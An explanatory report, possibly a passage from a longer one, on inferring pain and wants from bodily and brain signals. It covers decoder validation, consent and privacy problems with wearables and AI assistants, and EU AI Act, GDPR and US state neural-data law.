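Hawkins expects that only a small proportion of patients will be able to give informed consent in this way, because they tire easily and their attention fluctuates. For the rest, relatives or other representatives must decide, using the patient's earlier wishes or what they know of the patient's values. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that such representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time.

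A patient's answer may be too uncertain to base a life-support decision on but could still be used for smaller choices, such as which music to play or whether to turn the lights off. A mistake about these does little harm, and the patient can answer again later. Hawkins argues that such communication would be valuable even for patients who never recover, because it would give them back some control.

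### Pain without words

In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian man who had seemed vegetative for 12 years, whether he was in pain. His brain activity indicated "no". Most patients who can't speak can't answer this way either, so carers usually judge their pain from behaviour.

| Group | Example of a scale | What the observer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | Premature Infant Pain Profile | Facial movements, heart rate and blood oxygen, adjusted for the baby's maturity and alertness |
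| People with advanced dementia | Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia | Breathing, sounds, face, body language and how easily the person can be comforted |
| Unresponsive patients | Nociception Coma Scale-Revised | Movements, sounds and facial expression in response to something painful |

Observational pain scales make carers look for pain systematically, but none of the signs they list is specific to pain. Babies also cry from hunger, and people with dementia may moan because they are frightened. Paralysed patients may be in pain without showing any sign.

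The signs may also reflect nociception (the nervous system's response to actual or possible injury) without any feeling of pain. An expert task force concluded in 1994 that people in a persistent vegetative state could not be conscious of pain. Hawkins thinks this conclusion went too far, because doctors often misdiagnose such patients and researchers still disagree about which brain structures are necessary for pain. She recommends that doctors consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, but avoid sedating them so much that they cannot recover.

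Assuming that people who cannot speak feel no pain can cause them serious harm. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors thought a newborn's brain was too immature to feel pain.

Behaviour and brain activity can also give conflicting evidence. In a 2010 trial, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gave newborns either sugar solution or water before a routine heel prick. Sugar lowered the babies' scores on the behavioural scale but made no clear difference to their brains' response to the prick. Because the babies couldn't report what they felt, it's unclear whether sugar made the experience less unpleasant without affecting that response, or calmed their faces while they still felt the pain.

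### A brain signature of pain

In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure pain directly. They applied heat to volunteers' arms in an fMRI scanner, asked them to rate it, and trained a decoder on the results. The resulting pattern of brain activity, called the neurologic pain signature, distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in a new group with 93% sensitivity and specificity. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, stronger evidence than almost anything covered so far. A powerful painkiller also weakened the signature.

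It was less good at distinguishing physical pain from heartbreak. In people looking at a photograph of a former partner who had recently rejected them, specificity was 73% and sensitivity to physical pain was 85%, which gives a ratio of about 3. Later research gave mixed results on specificity:

- In 2016 Anjali Krishnan and colleagues found that the signature did not respond when people looked at pictures of others being hurt. This suggests that it is not just a sign of distress.
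- In the same year, Tim Salomons and colleagues studied two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. Pinpricks activated their "pain matrix", a set of regions that researchers often associate with pain, much as in other people. The study did not test Wager's signature, but it shows that activity in these regions alone is not proof of pain.
- In 2018 Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues combined 20 studies of placebos. Placebos moderately reduced the pain that people reported but hardly changed the signature.

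The placebo result suggests that the signature mainly follows signals from the body and misses some of what determines how much something hurts. A doctor who trusted the signature over a patient's words might tell someone who felt better that their pain had not changed.

Using the pain signature for people who can't speak raises another problem. In 2022 Xiaochun Han and colleagues found that the signature closely followed changes in a person's pain but was only modestly related to differences in pain between people. It therefore works best when a researcher can compare someone's readings with that person's own ratings. An unresponsive patient can't give ratings, so doctors would have to compare the patient's readings with other people's.

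These limits help explain why professional bodies still treat self-report as the standard for people who can give it. Researchers also relied on people's ratings to interpret the signature. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience and adds that activity in sensory nerves is not enough to establish it. It also states that a person who cannot communicate may still feel pain.

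### Checking a decoder without an answer

A decoder trained on people who can speak could fail when doctors use it on people who can't. A newborn's brain is still developing, and an injury may have destroyed or displaced the regions that the decoder relies on. Even if the same pattern appears, it may not accompany the same feeling. High accuracy in healthy adults doesn't rule out these failures, and researchers can't check for them directly because these patients can't report what they feel.

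Patients who recover can later say what they remember, as Hawkins's example shows, although they may have forgotten most of it. Researchers could also test a decoder on people with mild dementia, who can still describe their pain, and keep testing it as they lose their speech. If its results kept matching other signs of pain, researchers would have more reason to trust it.

Another check is to treat the suspected pain and see what changes. In a 2011 trial, Bettina Husebo and colleagues gave pain treatment, mostly paracetamol, to nursing-home residents with dementia and disturbed behaviour. After eight weeks, agitation was about 17% lower than in residents who received usual care. Paracetamol isn't a sedative, so some of the agitation probably came from pain. But the trial had no placebo, so the carers' expectations may have affected the result.

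Treatment can also do harm. In 2018 Caroline Hartley and colleagues reported a trial of morphine for premature babies undergoing painful procedures. They stopped the trial early because morphine affected the babies' breathing, and they found no sign that it reduced their pain.

For wants other than relief from pain, consistent choices are often better evidence than any sensor reading. Researchers who work with people with profound intellectual disabilities offer two objects at a time, in many combinations, and record which one the person reaches for. They swap the objects' positions to make sure the person isn't just choosing the one on the left. They can then check whether the person will repeatedly press a switch to get the preferred object. If someone keeps pressing a switch to hear music, they are choosing it, whereas a fast pulse when the music starts shows only a reaction.

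Carers can add what they have learned about one person. A daughter may know that her mother hums when she is anxious, which a general scale would miss. She learned this over years when her mother could still confirm or correct her guesses. Such knowledge can go out of date, and carers may see what they hope to see. They can notice their mistakes more easily if they write down in advance what they expect, such as less humming after a painkiller.

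Even a correct reading of pain wouldn't show what the person wants done about it. Someone near the end of life may prefer to put up with some pain to stay awake for a family visit. If they can no longer say so, the best evidence may be what they told people when they still could.

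## Can a person consent to having wants read from their body?

A company can ask permission before taking readings from someone who can speak, but agreeing to be measured is different from answering a question. A customer who doesn't want a travel agent to know how badly they need a holiday can say "just looking", change the subject or lie. They choose their words and know what they have said. A person wearing a sensor can't easily hold back a pulse or a brain response, and may learn what the company has inferred only when the conclusion appears on a screen, if at all.

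AI assistants linked to watches make this an everyday problem. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how people in the United States can connect the chatbot to Apple Health, which stores readings from Apple Watches and other devices. With permission, ChatGPT can use the readings in any conversation and send an update when it detects a new trend. OpenAI offers this as help with health, not as a way to find out what people want. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes an assistant built at the University of Ottawa that uses heart rate, tone of voice and text to detect distress before the wearer asks for help.

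An assistant that read wants from the body would need much the same data. Suppose the phone's owner connects a watch to the assistant because they want to sleep better, and a year later the assistant uses their pulse to decide which holidays to suggest. Doctors and researchers generally treat consent as valid if the person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and can withdraw later. The owner's consent could fail to meet any of these conditions.

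### Information about future uses

When someone connects a watch that records their pulse, the company can explain how it plans to use the recordings, but not what a better decoder will extract from them in five years.

Interaxon, the Canadian company that makes the Muse headband for sleep and meditation, used about 50,000 hours of customers' EEG to train an AI model before its privacy policy disclosed the practice, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). Bradbury (2026) reports in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* that the company revised the policy after journalists asked questions.

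Journalists from *Science* and the Pulitzer Center found that consumer companies hold tens of millions of hours of EEG recordings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. Several use the recordings to develop brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from many people's brain activity. Developers can then adapt the models to new tasks. Customers can't give informed consent to tasks that developers haven't yet chosen.

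Companies often fail to explain even their current practices. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) examined the policies of 30 companies that sell devices for recording or altering brain and nerve activity. They did this for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain and nerve data.

| What the company's documents contain | Companies, out of 30 |
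|---|---|
| A relevant privacy policy that buyers can read before paying | 22 |
| An explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| A meaningful commitment to announce policy changes | 10 |
| A right to withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
| A right to delete data | 14 |
| A commitment to tell customers about a security breach | 5 |

Genser and colleagues also conclude that 29 of the 30 companies can pass data to others. That total includes 20 companies whose policies allowed sharing in some circumstances and nine whose policies were unclear. The remaining company ruled it out. Counting the unclear policies is a sensible warning to buyers, but it doesn't show that those nine companies share data, since the audit examined only documents and not what the companies did.

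### Terms that few people read

Good information doesn't help people who don't read it. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a term requiring them to give up their first-born child.

The small screens of wearables make reading even harder. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* describes a survey of 106 users of health and fitness apps or devices, in which 53% said they did not know how their device handled their data.

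The rules can also change after someone has learned them. When the health feature launched in July 2026, MacRumors (2026) reported that ChatGPT would ask permission before using connected data to personalise a response. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for add-ons, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. This option is listed after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", so it appears to let ChatGPT read the data without asking each time. Users can still choose "Always ask", but someone who read about the feature in July and connected a watch in October might expect ChatGPT to ask by default.

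Even a careful reader may misunderstand what a measurement means. A person who agrees to "stress tracking" probably doesn't expect the score to rise when they are enjoying themselves, as it did for the Dutch students.

### Refusing at work and at school

Employees may understand the terms and still feel unable to refuse. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, had 15 people discuss an imaginary app that used a work device and a wearable sensor to tell workers about their own wellbeing. The app was optional, but managers encouraged workers to use it. The researchers concluded that an employer's power can make consent to such an app meaningless.

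The standard comes from advice on sexual consent, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. A worker who ticks a box to avoid an awkward conversation with a manager is not consenting enthusiastically and may not be consenting freely. Participants wanted changes to the technology and to workplace policy as well as a better consent form.

Refusing can also reveal information. Suppose the calmest employees share their readings to show that they are coping. Their manager may assume that everyone else is less calm, which gives the next calmest a reason to share too. Eventually, refusing looks like admitting that one isn't coping. The legal scholar Scott Peppet calls this "unraveling". A right to refuse doesn't prevent it if the manager can see who has refused.

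Many people expect such systems to harm them. For *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues asked 395 American adults about AI that infers workers' emotions. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, although they had just answered questions about potentially helpful uses. The researchers deliberately oversampled groups at greater risk of harm, such as people who had experienced mental illness, so the figure doesn't represent the whole country. In a later survey, nearly 600 Americans reported low comfort with emotion AI in all 11 settings they considered, including work and education, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025).

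Some of Corvite's participants expected to leave a job that used such a system, and others expected to act out the emotions their employer wanted. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) similarly describes emotion AI as a way to make workers look happy when they feel sad. If workers act out emotions, the employer learns less about how they feel.

*WELD* (2025) describes a project that recorded facial expressions at one organisation for years through its existing security infrastructure. The paper lists as a limitation of wearables that people must actively charge and wear them, but this also lets workers opt out on a bad day by taking the device off. Opting out is harder when the sensor is a camera on the wall.

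Pupils have even less power than employees, since a ten-year-old can't realistically refuse something that both teacher and parents want. In 2019 a primary school in Zhejiang, China, had children wear EEG headbands that reported their supposed level of attention to teachers and parents. The local authorities suspended the practice after a public outcry.

Some workers may nevertheless want this kind of help. *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (2026) discusses using bodily signals to help people with autism or intellectual disabilities notice rising distress before it becomes a crisis at work. The paper warns that, without limits, such guidance could turn into surveillance. A worker might welcome an alert that only they can see, but the same alert on a manager's screen could keep them from being promoted.

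### Changing one's mind

The owner of the watch can withdraw consent by disconnecting it, but this may not undo everything. OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days of disconnection, but information already in past chats remains until the user deletes them. Conversations that use health data can also create memories that influence later answers. An assistant with similar rules might keep suggesting beaches because of something it once inferred from the owner's pulse.

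Withdrawing consent is even harder after a company has trained a model on someone's data, because deleting the recording doesn't remove what the model learned from it. OpenAI states that it does not use connected health data to train its foundation models or to target advertisements. In *The health AI agent rush*, an opinion article comparing five health AI products, Christakis argues that such promises don't necessarily rule out using the data to improve a product, and that companies can change their policies.

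### People who never agreed

Sensors also collect data about people who have not accepted any terms. New Apple Watch features can transcribe nearby conversations for Apple's assistant, Siri, to summarise. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a journalist whose watch summarised a barista's chats with other customers, including personal details the journalist had not consciously heard. Apple leaves out information that identifies the speakers, but the customers had no chance to refuse.

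A camera that reads faces would also read the faces of passersby who haven't consented. Even a watch can reveal something about other people. If the wearer's pulse jumps every evening when a partner comes home, an assistant might draw conclusions about the relationship, even though the partner never agreed to this.

### Does removing names protect people?

Companies often respond to such concerns by removing names from the data, but bodily signals can still identify a person. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* reviews studies that re-identified people from wearable data without names, and reports that all of them achieved high accuracy, even with small fragments of data.

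*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (2018) tested whether people could be identified in a US health survey whose participants had worn activity monitors for several days. A program learned from some of the days, along with details such as age and sex, then matched records from the other days to the right person for about 95% of adults and 87% of children. Brain scans can be similarly distinctive. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues matched resting fMRI scans taken of 126 people on two different days with more than 90% accuracy.

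These methods require a second, named recording. An employer with named step counts for its staff might find those people in a nameless dataset, but a stranger without such records could not. Large datasets also give some protection. A program that wrongly matched one stranger in 10,000 would produce about 100 false matches among a million headband users. But if the searcher also knew the person's age and town, and only 1,000 users matched that description, the expected number would fall to 0.1.

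### Decoding inner speech

People's control over what they reveal depends partly on being able to think without speaking. Electrodes implanted in the brain could weaken that control.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe speech impairments who had electrodes meant to turn attempted speech into text. Trying to speak tires them, so the researchers tested whether imagined speech would work instead. Three participants imagined speaking sentences on request. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. When two participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

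The researchers then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One participant memorised sequences of three arrows, such as up, right, up, before moving a joystick. Decoders could distinguish the sequences better than chance, apparently because she was repeating the directions to herself. They could not when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised the same kind of movements as a drawing. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

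A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also recognise some inner speech, so a device might output words that its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards:

- They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. It ignored inner speech and still recognised attempted speech, but they tested this only on stored recordings.
- They programmed a decoder for inner speech to stay locked until the user silently said a keyword. In live tests with one participant, it was right about whether she had said the keyword 98.75% of the time.

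This is far from reading wants with a consumer device. The electrodes were inside the brain, while a headband records only from the scalp. The decoders had also trained on many sentences from the same person. Even with the implants, when participants thought freely about a favourite food or film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

Decoded words wouldn't necessarily express what a person wants. Kunz and colleagues found that the same brain areas also respond when people listen or read silently. A decoder might pick up "book now" because its user was reading an advertisement, or "I'd love a week in Spain" because they were remembering what a friend had said.

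### Harm from right and wrong readings

An accurate reading can harm people by exposing them. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $900 for a room that normally costs $600. If the hotel learned this from their pulse, it could charge $890. A company could also time its offers for moments when a person's resistance is low.

Research on personality suggests how useful such knowledge could be to advertisers. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that advertisements matched to people's personalities, as inferred from their Facebook "likes", led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software may have shown the versions to different kinds of people, so the true effect could be smaller. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for pulse or EEG.

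An inaccurate reading attributes a want to someone who doesn't have it. If the effects of a strong coffee are misread as a want, the phone's owner might be shown beaches for months, which is only annoying. The error is more serious if an employer's software flags a worker as wanting to leave, because the worker can do little except deny it.

People may not trust their own denials. In a 2018 study of skin conductance by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, the way a system labelled its readings influenced how participants thought they felt. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system knew more about their emotions than they did. AI assistants may encourage this by sounding too certain. A journalist writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that their recorded resting heart rate swung widely whenever they changed watches, but ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear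 sign about their health.

Better technology would reduce errors but expose people more. Corvite and colleagues likewise argue that some harms to workers would remain even if emotion AI became accurate and unbiased. A single reading can both expose and misrepresent a person if the system correctly detects a craving but wrongly reports that the person wants to give in to it.

### Do people need a right to mental privacy?

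In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights to address the dangers of neurotechnology: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They argued that ordinary privacy rules protect information that people have already expressed or recorded, whereas brain devices may reach its source. People can't easily filter what their brains reveal, and may not know that they are revealing it.

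Nita Farahany, in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), defends cognitive liberty as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including the right to use neurotechnology and the right to be free from interference. Farahany would implement it largely by updating existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. An expert report described in JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) urges states to create specific rules for neurotechnology and treat brain data as highly sensitive.

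Critics reply that existing rights already cover the problem. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has argued that adding poorly defined new rights could weaken human rights as a whole. According to Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out*, Lorena Flórez Rojas prefers to reinterpret rights such as freedom of thought and support them with stronger data rules, independent oversight and powers to fine companies or recall products. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2026) also wants to start with existing privacy and consumer protections.

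Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera object instead that the source of the data matters less than what others can learn from it and do with it. The evidence on wants supports them. A search history is better evidence of someone's holiday plans than their pulse is, and mouse movements revealed more than gaze did about which chatbot answers people preferred. A right that covered only brain data would leave out the signals that companies can most easily use.

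But existing privacy rules often rely on consent, which is weak for the reasons above. It would make more sense to limit inferences about what people feel or want, whatever data those inferences use. Inner speech may still deserve special protection, because if others can read a person's silent words, that person has nowhere private left to make up their mind.

### Which safeguards would help?

Engineers can remove some of the problems even while philosophers disagree about consent. For example, the watch can process the data itself, so that the raw recordings never leave it. This protects against leaks and unexpected later uses. But if the watch sends the assistant a conclusion such as "wants a beach holiday", that reveals more than the heartbeat data would.

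Deleting recordings quickly would stop companies from running new decoders on old data. Decoders work best when adjusted to what is normal for each person, but a device can keep that baseline without keeping the recordings. For example, a watch can update a running average of its wearer's pulse with every reading and then delete the reading. It would still store 58 as the wearer's normal pulse, with no record of how they reacted to a particular advertisement.

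Showing people the inference lets them correct it, provided the wording doesn't persuade them that it's right. A message such as "Your pulse rose while this page was open" leaves the person wearing the sensor to supply the explanation. The message should also be private, or it will reveal their reaction to anyone who can see the screen.

A system that asks before acting on a bodily signal restores much of what is good about an ordinary question. But a signal as weak as a racing heart would lead it to ask many needless questions, and people might start clicking "yes" without thinking.

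The keyword in Kunz's experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which the sensor is off for this purpose until the person turns it on. The phone's owner could press a button labelled "use my reactions for this search", and the assistant would stop reading the sensor and delete the recordings when the search ended. The owner would know what they had agreed to and when it would stop. People can probably give valid consent to something this narrow, even if they can't consent to every future use of a year of heart-rate recordings.

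A consent button does not protect an employee whose manager expects them to press it. Protecting that employee would require limits on what the manager is allowed to ask for.

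## What does the law allow?

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their bodies, with a few exceptions. In most other settings, the Act allows these systems but places duties on the companies that make and use them. The United States has no equivalent national law, although several states now protect brain data.

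### What counts as emotion recognition in Europe

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks the latest changes, shows no change to this definition.

The EU AI Act's definition of biometric data includes data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, even if nobody uses it to identify anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give heartbeats, EEG, eye tracking, voice and typing rhythm as examples, but exclude the content of typed text. The Act's rules on emotion recognition therefore apply to software that infers anger from how a customer types, but not to software that infers it from the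 words.

This distinction makes more sense as a way to protect what people can't easily hold back than as a way to protect them from accurate readings, since AI models have often judged people's feelings better from words than from faces.

The Act's recitals (introductory notes) list examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, excitement and satisfaction. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that detects a driver falling asleep is not an emotion recognition system. Software that counts a newsreader's smiles is not one either, unless it uses them to infer an emotion.

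### The ban at work and in education

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban extends to recruitment and school admissions. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. A certified medical device used for therapy may qualify, but general monitoring for stress or burnout does not. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing fraud.

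The ban on inferring workers' emotions has no exception for consent, so an employer could not avoid it by making a wearable optional. This removes much of the pressure on employees to agree.

The recitals give two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and may not generalise, which are three of the weaknesses Barrett and colleagues found in research on faces. Better technology would weaken this reason but not the second, which is the imbalance of power at work and in education.

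The ban doesn't protect customers. A shop may analyse the emotions of people at the till, provided that it doesn't also track the cashier.

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out that the Commission's guidelines are non-binding, so the courts could interpret the ban differently.

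The best-known European penalty came before the Act and relied on data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then worth more than €600,000, for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. It also ordered the bank to stop. The authority was concerned about the bank's employees as well as its customers, because employees are in a weak position to object.

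### A notice now and stricter rules later

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they must disclose that the system is operating, but that this rule doesn't require them to say what it is for. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal system lawful, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* warns, so an employer could not avoid the ban by putting up a sign in the office.

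The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, and the Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. If a travel company runs an emotion-reading assistant on its website, the company must inform visitors. It is less clear who must inform people who install an assistant on their own phones, because the user might be the only person "using" it. The company behind the assistant could still have duties as its provider.

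The Act also classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national supervision were not ready. The omnibus did not change the ban on inferring emotions or postpone the duty to inform people.

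Products already on the market by December 2027 will generally be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. A company could therefore start selling a mood-reading watch in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting those rules, as long as it didn't change the design significantly.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, for example, a smartwatch that infers moods from heart rate or voice is high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

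### Is a preference an emotion?

A company might argue that its assistant infers only a preference, which is neither an emotion nor an intention. Whether this works probably depends on what the company means by "preference":

- If the assistant detects that the holiday excites someone, it is inferring an emotion, because excitement is on the Act's list. Calling the result "purchase interest" probably wouldn't help. The draft guidelines interpret "emotions or intentions" broadly and warn companies against avoiding the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude".
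- If the assistant concludes that someone plans to book the holiday, it seems to be inferring an intention.
- If it concludes only that someone generally likes beaches more than mountains, the company has a better argument. A lasting taste is not obviously a feeling or a plan.

Decoders trained on purchases are harder to classify, because they may predict what people will buy without estimating any emotion. A company could argue that it forecasts behaviour without inferring intentions, since the Act doesn't define "intentions" and people sometimes do things they intended not to do, as when they relapse.

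Even then, the company might have to inform people. The Act applies the same duty to biometric categorisation systems, which use biometric data to assign people to categories, and "likes beaches" could be such a category. The Act makes an exception for features that are a minor part of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but the company would find it hard to show that reading a customer's pulse is strictly necessary for selling a holiday.

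The EU AI Act bans some inferences about wants in every setting. It prohibits categorising individuals by their biometric data to infer their sexual orientation, among other sensitive characteristics. A modern, AI-based version of the Canadian government's pupil test would therefore be illegal in the EU even if it worked.

The distinction between emotions and intentions matters most at work, because the text of the ban mentions only emotions. Suppose software infers from an employee's face on video calls that they intend to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban seems not to cover this software, while the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering intentions too. Under the narrower reading, an employer could not use AI to detect that a worker is unhappy but could use it to detect that the worker plans to resign. That would be strange, because an employer is more likely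 to deny someone a promotion for planning to leave than for being unhappy.

Inferring preferences can also bring a system under stricter rules. Providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk requirements by showing that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. They can't do this if the system profiles people, which includes predicting their preferences or interests. An emotion-reading assistant that also predicts purchases therefore can't qualify for the exemption.

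### Health and biometric data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person, including conclusions a company has drawn about them, such as their preferences, whatever the company calls these. The company needs a legal basis for using the data and has to explain what it is using them for. If someone connected a watch to track their sleep, the company can't simply start using the readings to sell holidays. People can also object to profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company then has to stop.

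The GDPR gives stronger protection to some kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person. Companies generally need explicit consent to use them, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive information indirectly.

A year of pulse readings could reveal a heart condition or a pregnancy, though a reading from one evening may reveal little about the wearer's health. EEG can reveal epilepsy or a sleep disorder. Companies are therefore safer treating both pulse and EEG readings as health data, even if they only want to sell something.

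If a company uses a recording of a face to judge feelings rather than identity, the recording can be biometric data under the AI Act but ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The Hungarian authority treated the data in the bank's voice analysis as ordinary personal data and still found the analysis unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict between the two laws, because under a recital of the AI Act, its term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's narrower one. If courts adopted the narrower meaning, the AI Act's rules might not apply to systems that can't identify anyone. The Commission prefers the broader reading, which fits the wording of the AI Act's definition better.

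### Brain data in the United States

In American law, protection depends much more on where the data came from. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects brain data collected in medical care but usually not data from consumer devices (Revision Legal, *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*). The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company breaking its own privacy promises.

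States have begun to fill the gap. Most of their laws refer to the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves connecting them to the rest of the body).

| State | In effect since | What the law counts as neural data | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity, if used for identification | Consent before use |
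| California | January 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity, but not information inferred from non-neural data | People can limit some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity, but not its downstream physical effects | Express consent, including for marketing |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of central nervous activity only | Use only if reasonably necessary or with consent |

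Colorado's law protects neural data only if it is used, or intended to be used, to identify someone, and this condition greatly weakens the law. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) contrasts it with Connecticut's law, which has no such condition. If a company already knew who a customer was from their account and used EEG to work out what they wanted, it could argue that Colorado's protection for neural data didn't apply.

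California's and Montana's definitions would probably exclude skin conductance readings because the sensor measures sweat, not the activity of the nerves that control the sweat glands. Connecticut's definition would exclude them because those nerves are peripheral. Montana's law lists pupil dilation and breathing rate among the physical effects it leaves out.

The consent rules differ too. Californians who want a company to limit its use of their data have to tell it to, whereas Montana requires the company to get consent. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes Montana's rules as the most extensive of the four. According to the magazine, Connecticut also requires consent before a company sells neural data or uses it for targeted advertising.

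In 2026, Vermont became the fifth state with a neural data law, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it when the article appeared. An earlier version of Vermont's bill would have let individuals sue companies, but most of the bills proposed in 2026 relied on state attorneys general for enforcement, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

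Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study how companies use neural data and recommend protections. The study would also consider related data, such as heart rate and eye movements, that can reveal mental states. The bill would not itself create consent rules, and Congress has not passed it.

### Faces in Illinois and pulses in Washington

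Older or broader state laws apply to some of the signals that neural data laws leave out. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written permission before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of facial geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one payment for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company.

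This right to sue has made the Illinois law unusually powerful. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for people in photographs. In 2024 a federal court allowed most of a lawsuit against HireVue to proceed. Job applicants alleged that the company's video interview software had collected their facial geometry while assessing them.

The law less clearly covers software that reads a person's expression but can't recognise them. In another 2024 case, *Zellmer v. Meta*, a federal appeals court ruled that the law covers a scan only if it can identify someone. An emotion-reading company might avoid liability by showing that its measurements can't identify anyone.

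Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects information that reveals a person's health, and lists vital signs and bodily functions as examples. It also covers conclusions about health that a company draws from other data. The act is therefore more likely to protect a pulse reading from a watch than any of the neural data laws in the table are.

### Chile and UNESCO

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company kept his brain data in its cloud and that he couldn't export his recordings without paying for a licence.

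Emotiv replied that users had agreed to its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered the company to delete his data. It held that research on people's brain data requires specific consent, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The case is an important precedent against relying on users' acceptance of general terms. But it concerned the storage and reuse of recordings, so the court did not have to decide whether a company may infer what someone wants.

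UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use for children. It also addresses data from outside the brain, such as eye movements, that can reveal mental states. The recommendation isn't binding, so people can't sue a company under it, but governments may draw on it when they write new laws.

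### One purchase and three sensors

Suppose the phone's owner uses a shopping assistant at home. It reads their pulse from a watch, their face through a camera and their EEG through a headband, and infers that they want to buy the beach holiday. The table shows which of these readings each law would protect if it applied to the company.

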